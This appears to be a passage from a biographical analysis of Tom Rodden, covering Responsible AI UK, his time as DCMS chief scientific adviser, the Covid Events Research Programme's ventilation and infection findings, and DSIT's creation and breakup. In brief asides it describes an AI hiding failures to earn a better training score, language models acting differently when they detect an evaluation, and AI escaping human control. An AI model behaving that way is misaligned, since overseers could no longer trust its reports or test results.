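Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is the national programme that followed the Hub. It wrote the white paper with the European Trustworthy AI Association after an April 2025 workshop in London, drawing on the Hub's work and on similar programmes in France and Germany. Rodden was neither an author nor a participant.

According to the paper, governments and researchers largely agree on principles such as fairness, transparency and human oversight, but turning these into instructions for engineers is much harder. For example, general-purpose software for detecting bias often doesn't provide the evidence that regulators require in medicine and other high-stakes fields. Companies also release many systems without a clear plan for monitoring them afterwards, even though the data and the rules keep changing.

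RAi UK also recommends involving users and experts in the relevant field from the start, and reports that this made systems more trustworthy and usable in Hub projects. Rodden's earlier work would lead one to expect this result, but the white paper contains no measurements to support it, which is disappointing after decades of this kind of research. RAi UK calls for more evaluation of how such involvement affects trustworthiness.

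The paper takes a more sceptical view of trust than the Hub's slogan might suggest. It argues that people sometimes ought to trust a system less, and that they need to learn when to rely on it.

Their most awkward finding is that nobody can list all the conditions in which a large language model has to be safe. Engineers normally certify an autonomous system for stated conditions, called its operational design domain. A delivery robot might be approved for pavements, in daylight, at walking speed, and testers can check those conditions. But the same language model may draft a contract and give medical advice, so much of what researchers learned about assuring robots and vehicles will not carry over easily to the AI systems that most people now use.

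### Responsible AI UK

Rodden's role in RAi UK is much clearer. The programme began in May 2023. In June, the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham researchers receive share of £31 million* (2023) named him as co-chair of the consortium's leadership team, while he was still at DCMS. RAi UK later listed him as chair of its executive management team, which sets the strategy and tries to balance spending and effort across research, skills, public engagement and other activities. Ramchurn is the chief executive.

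He seems to have kept the position. His entry on the programme's website, RAi UK's *Professor Tom Rodden CBE FRS FREng FBCS FACM*, includes the CBE he received in 2025, so someone has updated it since then. But it still lists him as Nottingham's "incoming" pro-vice-chancellor, so it isn't conclusive evidence.

The original award was £31 million, and RAi UK now gives its funding as £35 million. The difference may come from later additions, since UKRI provided extra money for some projects. The largest grants went to Keystone Projects, for which RAi UK (2023) offered £10 million in awards of £2 million to £3.5 million. The programme's funding runs until March 2028.

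One Keystone Project, PROBabLE Futures, is a four-year study of AI in policing and the courts. Its researchers are concerned that uncertainty gets lost as information moves through the justice system. Suppose face recognition software finds a likely match that has a one in five chance of being wrong. An officer writes that the system "identified" the suspect, and by the time the case reaches court, nobody mentions the chance of error. Keeping that figure with the evidence is much the same problem as provenance in the disaster example. The team is preparing a checklist for police forces and has given evidence to several government bodies, according to RAi UK (2025).

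A smaller project at Sheffield Hallam consulted police specialists and the public and turned the results into 12 principles of accountability, with guidance and an assessment tool for police forces. Another, led from Swansea, helps communities build speech recognition for languages with little recorded data.

By August 2025, RAi UK's researchers had recorded 157 publications and 36 cases of influence on policy. In September, the programme and two other research hubs held the first UK AI Research Symposium, for 340 people from 59 institutions, and scheduled a second for November 2026. The programme has been busy, but these figures are weak evidence that AI systems in Britain have become more responsible. The researchers reported the outputs themselves, and "influence on policy" needn't mean that a policy changed. Better evidence would be that a police force made fewer mistakes after using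 the checklist.

Rodden can take some credit for how the programme chose its priorities, but the findings are the work of its researchers, most of whom are at other universities.

### Human-centred research and advanced AI

At the launch of RAi UK, Rodden said that as these technologies spread, research "must focus as much on the human and human society as the AI". This is his most direct statement as a researcher about AI, and it fits his work since Lancaster.

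He did not mention catastrophic risk, the possibility that people will use advanced AI to cause mass harm or lose control of it. Nor did he mention alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. The 2014 article doesn't address either in those terms, though it does raise the question of who should have control. These omissions don't show whether he dismisses the risks or privately worries about them.

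Human-centred research and alignment research mostly deal with different failures. In the disaster example, the rescuers depend on a drone to request help when it gets into difficulty. A researcher in Rodden's tradition would observe whether anyone notices the request, understands it and can take over. An alignment researcher would ask whether the drone's software will request help at all, or whether it has learned in training to hide failures because that earns a better score.

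Neither can replace the other. A perfectly aligned face recognition system could still help convict an innocent person if the court misunderstands its output, and a well-designed control panel is little use if the software behind it sends false reports. RAi UK acknowledges part of this problem, noting that language models may change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, and that their explanations don't necessarily reveal why they acted as they did. This undermines the idea that a system can be trustworthy in principle, because certifying it depends on reliable tests.

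The main disagreement is probably about how much people can learn from mistakes. Rodden's habit of learning from prototypes works well when failures are small and visible, but if an advanced AI system escaped human control, there might be no chance to try again. People who think that is likely will want far more alignment work before anyone deploys such systems. Those who expect AI to fail gradually and visibly have more reason to favour field studies.

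RAi UK researchers contributed to the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, in which about 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assessed the risks of advanced AI, including these larger dangers. Ramchurn was a senior adviser, but his main subject was sustainability. Most of RAi UK's own projects, however, are about the use of AI in particular settings, such as hospitals, schools and police forces.

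## What did he do as a chief scientific adviser in government?

Rodden went straight from EPSRC to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) in January 2019. The University of Nottingham's *Computer Science Professor selected for top scientific adviser role* (2018) quotes him as hoping for "a vibrant creative economy" and a country at the leading edge of digital technology. He left in September 2023. Tom Crick took over that November, according to the UK government's *Professor Tom Crick MBE*.

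### The job

Most UK ministries have a chief scientific adviser (CSA), usually a senior scientist on loan from a university. The government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials* (2025) describes the job as advising the secretary of state, other ministers and officials, and challenging the department when the evidence behind a policy is weak. A CSA with concerns about the department's science should raise them internally first, and can then go to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. This guidance was published after Rodden's term, but Nottingham listed much the same duties when he was appointed.

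If a minister wanted to make websites check their users' ages, the chief scientific adviser might look into how often the software mistakes a 19-year-old for a child. The adviser might warn that the only trial was too small to tell, but the minister could still go ahead.

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, a separate post that Rodden never held, advises the prime minister and cabinet on all subjects, runs the Government Office for Science and reports to the cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service. The adviser also helps to recruit departmental CSAs and set their objectives. Patrick Vallance held the post for most of Rodden's term, and Angela McLean took over in April 2023.

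A CSA's influence depends on the department. Older guidance called the CSA a "licensed dissident". In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), MPs asked several advisers whether the label fitted. Tamsin Mather, covering half of the defence post, preferred "critical friend". She had not met a minister in almost four months, though she hadn't asked to. Lucy Chappell, the health department's CSA, saw her ministers regularly and also ran the National Institute for Health and Care Research.

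The office at DCMS is modest. DCMS says its team commissions quick reviews of evidence and can call on 48 outside experts. The team also helps lead a research programme that began in 2022/23, while Rodden was in post, and is worth up to £8.3 million over three years. By comparison, the health department spends about £2 billion on science.

### The Events Research Programme

Rodden's best-documented work at DCMS came during the Covid pandemic. Restrictions had closed theatres, stadiums and nightclubs, or left them open with too few customers to cover their costs. In February 2021, the prime minister asked for a review of how large crowds could return without social distancing. This led to the Events Research Programme, which let selected events go ahead while researchers studied them.

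The DCMS secretary of state led the Events Research Programme, according to the UK government's *Terms of Reference Events Research Programme*. The programme's chief advisers were Nicholas Hytner, a theatre director, and David Ross, a businessman. A Science Board under Theresa Marteau, a behavioural scientist, agreed the research plans and oversaw their quality and ethics. The UK government's *Events Research Programme* (2021), the report on the first phase, lists Rodden as one of the board's ten members.

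Universities and a crowd-movement company did the research itself. The University of Liverpool credits Iain Buchan with leading work that informed the first phase, and the Science Media Centre lists both Buchan and Rodden at the press briefing on the results. Nottingham did not run any of the core studies, so Rodden avoided an obvious conflict of interest.

Nottingham's profile, *Professor Tom Rodden*, says he provided "scientific leadership" for the programme. That is fair if it means he was the senior scientist in the department responsible. He didn't chair the board, and the published reports don't credit him with running any of the studies.

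The profile also gives the programme 37 events and over 5 million attendees. A UK government press release from August 2021, *Government data shows mass events can take place safely*, also mentions 37 trial events, but the final summary, the UK government's *Event Research Programme (ERP)* (2021), gives 31. The difference may come from how Euro 2020 football matches were counted. The list in the UK government's *Information on the Events Research Programme* (2021) has 31 entries, one of which covers seven of these matches. Counting them separately gives 37.

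Nottingham's attendance figure is harder to defend. The final summary, which is the better source, says that over two million people took part, less than half of Nottingham's total.

### Air and crowds

The programme ran from April to July 2021. About 58,000 people attended the nine pilots in its first phase, which included the World Snooker Championship, the FA Cup Final and two nights at a Liverpool nightclub. Later phases added much larger events, such as Wimbledon, the British Grand Prix and the Latitude music festival.

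Researchers measured carbon dioxide, which people breathe out, because a high level indoors suggests that they are breathing each other's air. A space that stays below 800 parts per million is well ventilated, while one that regularly exceeds 1,500 needs attention. Across the programme, the team put 370 monitors in 179 spaces. Levels stayed below 1,500 in 161 of the spaces, and the average over an event was below 800 in 170.

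The nightclub was the main exception in the first phase. Carbon dioxide in front of the stage, where people were dancing, stayed above 2,000 parts per million on the first night. The UK government warned against drawing broad conclusions about nightclubs because this was the only one tested in that phase and it was in a converted warehouse.

Cameras recorded where people gathered, and combining this with the carbon dioxide measurements was probably the programme's most useful idea. At the Carabao Cup Final at Wembley, carbon dioxide stayed low in the crowded open-air seats. It rose sharply at the indoor bars and food stands before the match and at half-time, although the crowd there was much thinner. A rule based only on whether a venue is "outdoors" would not account for this difference. Organisers could reduce the risk by improving the ventilation around the bars or staggering arrivals,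 without necessarily removing seats.

The cameras also showed that, at first-phase events that required face coverings, about 96% of seated spectators wore them correctly, but only 2% of people in the food and drink areas had one on.

None of this measured infection directly. The virus can't spread in a stuffy room if nobody there has it, and an infected person shouting close to someone's face can pass it on even in fresh air.

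### Infections

The first phase found 28 cases that might have been connected to its events. This number means very little because few people in England had the virus at the time, there was no comparison group, and only 15% of participants returned both the laboratory tests requested before and after the event. The Science Board had said from the start that these pilots could not provide direct evidence of transmission. ArtsProfessional reported that industry bodies nevertheless seized on the absence of "substantial outbreaks", while researchers called the findings misleading and potentially very damaging to the arts.

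The second phase had similar problems. In the UK government's *Science Board Statement on evidence from Phase II* (2021), the board said that any estimate of transmission would be "extremely tentative". The researchers had hoped that 80% of people would return their tests, but they couldn't offer rewards for doing so because that would have involved sharing test data with event organisers, which attendees hadn't consented to. Rodden and Ewa Luger had argued years earlier that asking for consent only once works badly when data is put to new uses, and here the problem weakened a public health study that Rodden was helping to oversee.

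The third phase used a better method, the self-controlled case series, which compares the same people at different times. The UK government's *A self-controlled case series study to measure the risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2021) explains that someone infected at an event would probably test positive three to nine days later. The researchers compared the rate of positive tests in those days with the rate in the same people on days 1, 2 and 10 to 16. This removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as age or how sociable they generally are.

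It doesn't remove changes in how often people take tests. Some events asked everyone to test afterwards, which would turn up extra cases even if the event had been harmless. To correct for this, the researchers also looked at negative tests:

adjusted ratio = rate ratio for positive tests ÷ rate ratio for negative tests

If positive tests tripled in the high-risk days but negative tests doubled, the adjusted ratio would be 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that attending made no difference. The researchers also allowed for changes in how common the virus was in each region. Their results were:

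| Type of event | People testing positive | Adjusted ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly outdoor, unseated (Latitude, Tramlines, Goodwood) | 2,012 | 1.70 | 1.52–1.89 |
| Mainly outdoor, seated (including Wimbledon and the Grand Prix) | 783 | 1.12 | 0.95–1.30 |
| Indoor, seated (theatre and opera) | 30 | 1.16 | 0.53–2.57 |
| Mainly outdoor, partly seated (Open golf) | 532 | 0.65 | 0.51–0.83 |

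The festival result is the strongest. The risk of infection for people at Latitude was about 0.9% in the baseline period. A 70% increase raises it to 1.53%, which means roughly six extra infections per thousand people. Travel and camping may account for some of the increase.

The theatre result is nearly useless, because with only 30 cases the data are consistent with anything from half the risk to more than double. Some of the theatres were also at most half full.

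The golf result is odd because, taken literally, it means that going to the Open cut people's risk by about a third. A day on a golf course may have been safer than what those spectators would otherwise have done, but the corrections may also have missed something. If so, the other ratios could be somewhat wrong too.

The researchers had attendance data for about 3% of the people at some events and 90% at others. They also left out the Euro 2020 matches. The programme's worst night was the final, when staff stopped checking people's Covid status for a time because they feared a crush at the gates. NHS Test and Trace, the national contact-tracing service, later identified 2,295 people in or around the stadium who were probably infectious and 3,404 who might have caught the virus around the time of the match. Many of them had no ticket, so comparing these numbers with the official attendance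 would be misleading.

### How ministers used the results

Nottingham's profile says the programme's sensors allowed large events "to open safely". The programme informed the rules for events, but under its terms of reference, it was not responsible for the timing of reopening. Ministers lifted almost all of England's legal restrictions in July 2021, after the first-phase report. The infection study, which provided the programme's best evidence on infection, came out four months later, too late to affect that decision.

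In August, the government announced that its data showed mass events could take place safely, with cases mostly at or below infection rates in the community. The Grand Prix was one of its main examples. Test and Trace had recorded 585 cases among a crowd of over 350,000, or about 0.17%, when around 1.5% of people in England had the virus.

This comparison is unfair. The national figure came from a survey that tested a sample of the population, whether or not they felt ill. The Grand Prix figure included only people who got tested, completed contact tracing and mentioned the race, so it would have looked low even if the virus had spread widely at the event. The UK government's *ERP Reporting Dashboard explainer* (2021), published the same day as the press release, was much more careful. It said that nobody could attribute these cases to particular events, and that an estimate of the risk would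 have to wait for the full analysis.

The trials of the NHS COVID Pass, which let people prove their Covid status on a phone, had more practical results. Queues grew, some spectators missed the start of events, and phones lost their signal in the crowd. When the app showed only the pass, and not the health records behind it, the share of people who could get into the app at the venue rose from about 75% to 96%. HCI researchers study this sort of problem, though the UK government doesn't say who thought of the change.

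Ministers used these trials when planning "Plan B", a set of winter measures that would have made vaccination the only acceptable proof for entry to some venues. The trials had also accepted a negative test or a recent infection, so they showed how to run checks at the door but not whether a vaccine-only rule would reduce infections. The EMG Transmission Subgroup, which advised the government's emergency science committee, thought such a rule would probably do little to stop the virus spreading at festivals, although it might persuade more people to get vaccinated. When ministers introduced Plan B that December, they also accepted negative tests.

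The programme's final summary also called for better methods of linking ticket sales, test results and health records without exposing people's private information. Researchers will need these methods in the next pandemic, and they are difficult to build during an emergency.

### Online harms, cybersecurity and AI

The main evidence for Rodden's influence on digital regulation is the University of Nottingham's *International research leader Prof Tom Rodden receives CBE in New Year Honours*, from February 2025. It credits his work as CSA with helping to shape government regulation of online harms, cybersecurity and new technologies including AI. The claim is plausible, since advising on such subjects was his job, but it comes from a tribute by his employer that names no document, recommendation or decision. CSAs give most of their advice in private, so the policies don't show how much he contributed.

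The central idea on online harms predated his appointment. Carnegie UK's *Submission to Lords Communications and Digital Committee Enquiry into Digital Regulation* (2021) explains that Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, began developing it in early 2018. They proposed giving online companies a legal duty of care, enforced by a regulator. Companies would have to take reasonable steps to protect users from foreseeable harm, much as an employer must keep a workplace safe.

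DCMS and the Home Office adopted the idea in their *Online Harms White Paper* of April 2019, three months after Rodden arrived. It became law as the Online Safety Act in October 2023, a month after he left. He could have influenced much in between, such as the department's view of how reliably software can find harmful posts, but he didn't originate the policy.

DCMS's work on cybersecurity included rules for internet-connected products such as cameras and doorbells. It published a voluntary code for manufacturers in October 2018, and the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 let ministers make parts of it compulsory. The rules ban easily guessed default passwords and require companies to state how long they will provide security updates. The second requirement would help the family in the earlier example, whose heating controller might outlast its manufacturer's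 support. Rodden had worked on connected homes for two decades and would have been a natural person to consult, but it's unclear from the tribute whether anyone did.

The government set out its approach to AI regulation in a policy paper in July 2022, while DCMS was still responsible for digital policy. It wanted existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, to apply a common set of principles in their own fields. The new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) developed this into a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023. Its five principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge a decision. DCMS had lost responsibility for AI by then, so the white paper was not one of Rodden's achievements there, even if he advised on the earlier proposals.

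Vallance's part in technology regulation is much easier to trace than Rodden's, because the tribute to Rodden gives no comparable details. Vallance began a series of reviews of how the government should regulate new technologies, including digital ones. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), McLean told MPs that ministers had accepted every recommendation so far.

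Parliament's records don't necessarily show what Rodden did as an adviser, because ministers and policy officials usually defend a department's plans in Parliament. For example, UK Parliament lists DCMS minister Chris Philp and Lizzie Greenhalgh as the witnesses at a hearing on digital regulation after September 2021.

### Was he also DSIT's adviser?

Rodden almost certainly did not move, at least formally, to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created on 7 February 2023. Sunak moved DCMS's digital and technology group into the new department. DCMS lost "Digital" from its name but kept its initials, and Rodden stayed there as chief scientific adviser for another seven months. Someone who saw his name next to AI policy in 2023 could easily have assumed that he had moved with the group.

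His government biography, also called *Professor Tom Rodden*, lists his posts at EPSRC and DCMS but none at DSIT. DSIT's *Candidate Information Pack* shows that the new department was advertising for a CSA, with a closing date of 11 December 2023. DSIT (2024) announced in April that Chris Johnson would take the job, calling him the department's "first" CSA.

Johnson's account matches this. He told MPs in January 2025 that Dave Smith, the national technology adviser, and McLean had come before him. Smith also wrote the foreword to DSIT's February 2024 list of research questions, a document that a CSA would normally be responsible for.

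None of these sources mentions an interim or shared post for Rodden. He may well have kept talking to the officials who had moved, since he had worked with their group for four years. But that would have been informal help, and biographers shouldn't describe it as a second job.

### The end of DSIT

DSIT lasted a little over three years. *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* (Dunlop, 2026) describes how Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, split it between three parts of government in 2026. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. Digital policy returned to the culture department, which put "Digital" back in its name. AI went to the centre of government, under the Cabinet Office and a new office for the prime minister and cabinet.

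Dunlop thinks this was a mistake, because DSIT had only just recovered from being set up and could consider AI together with the rest of digital policy. The change gives the culture department's CSA back much of what Rodden covered when he started in 2019. AI is the large exception, and an adviser there who wants to influence its regulation will now have to persuade people in another department.
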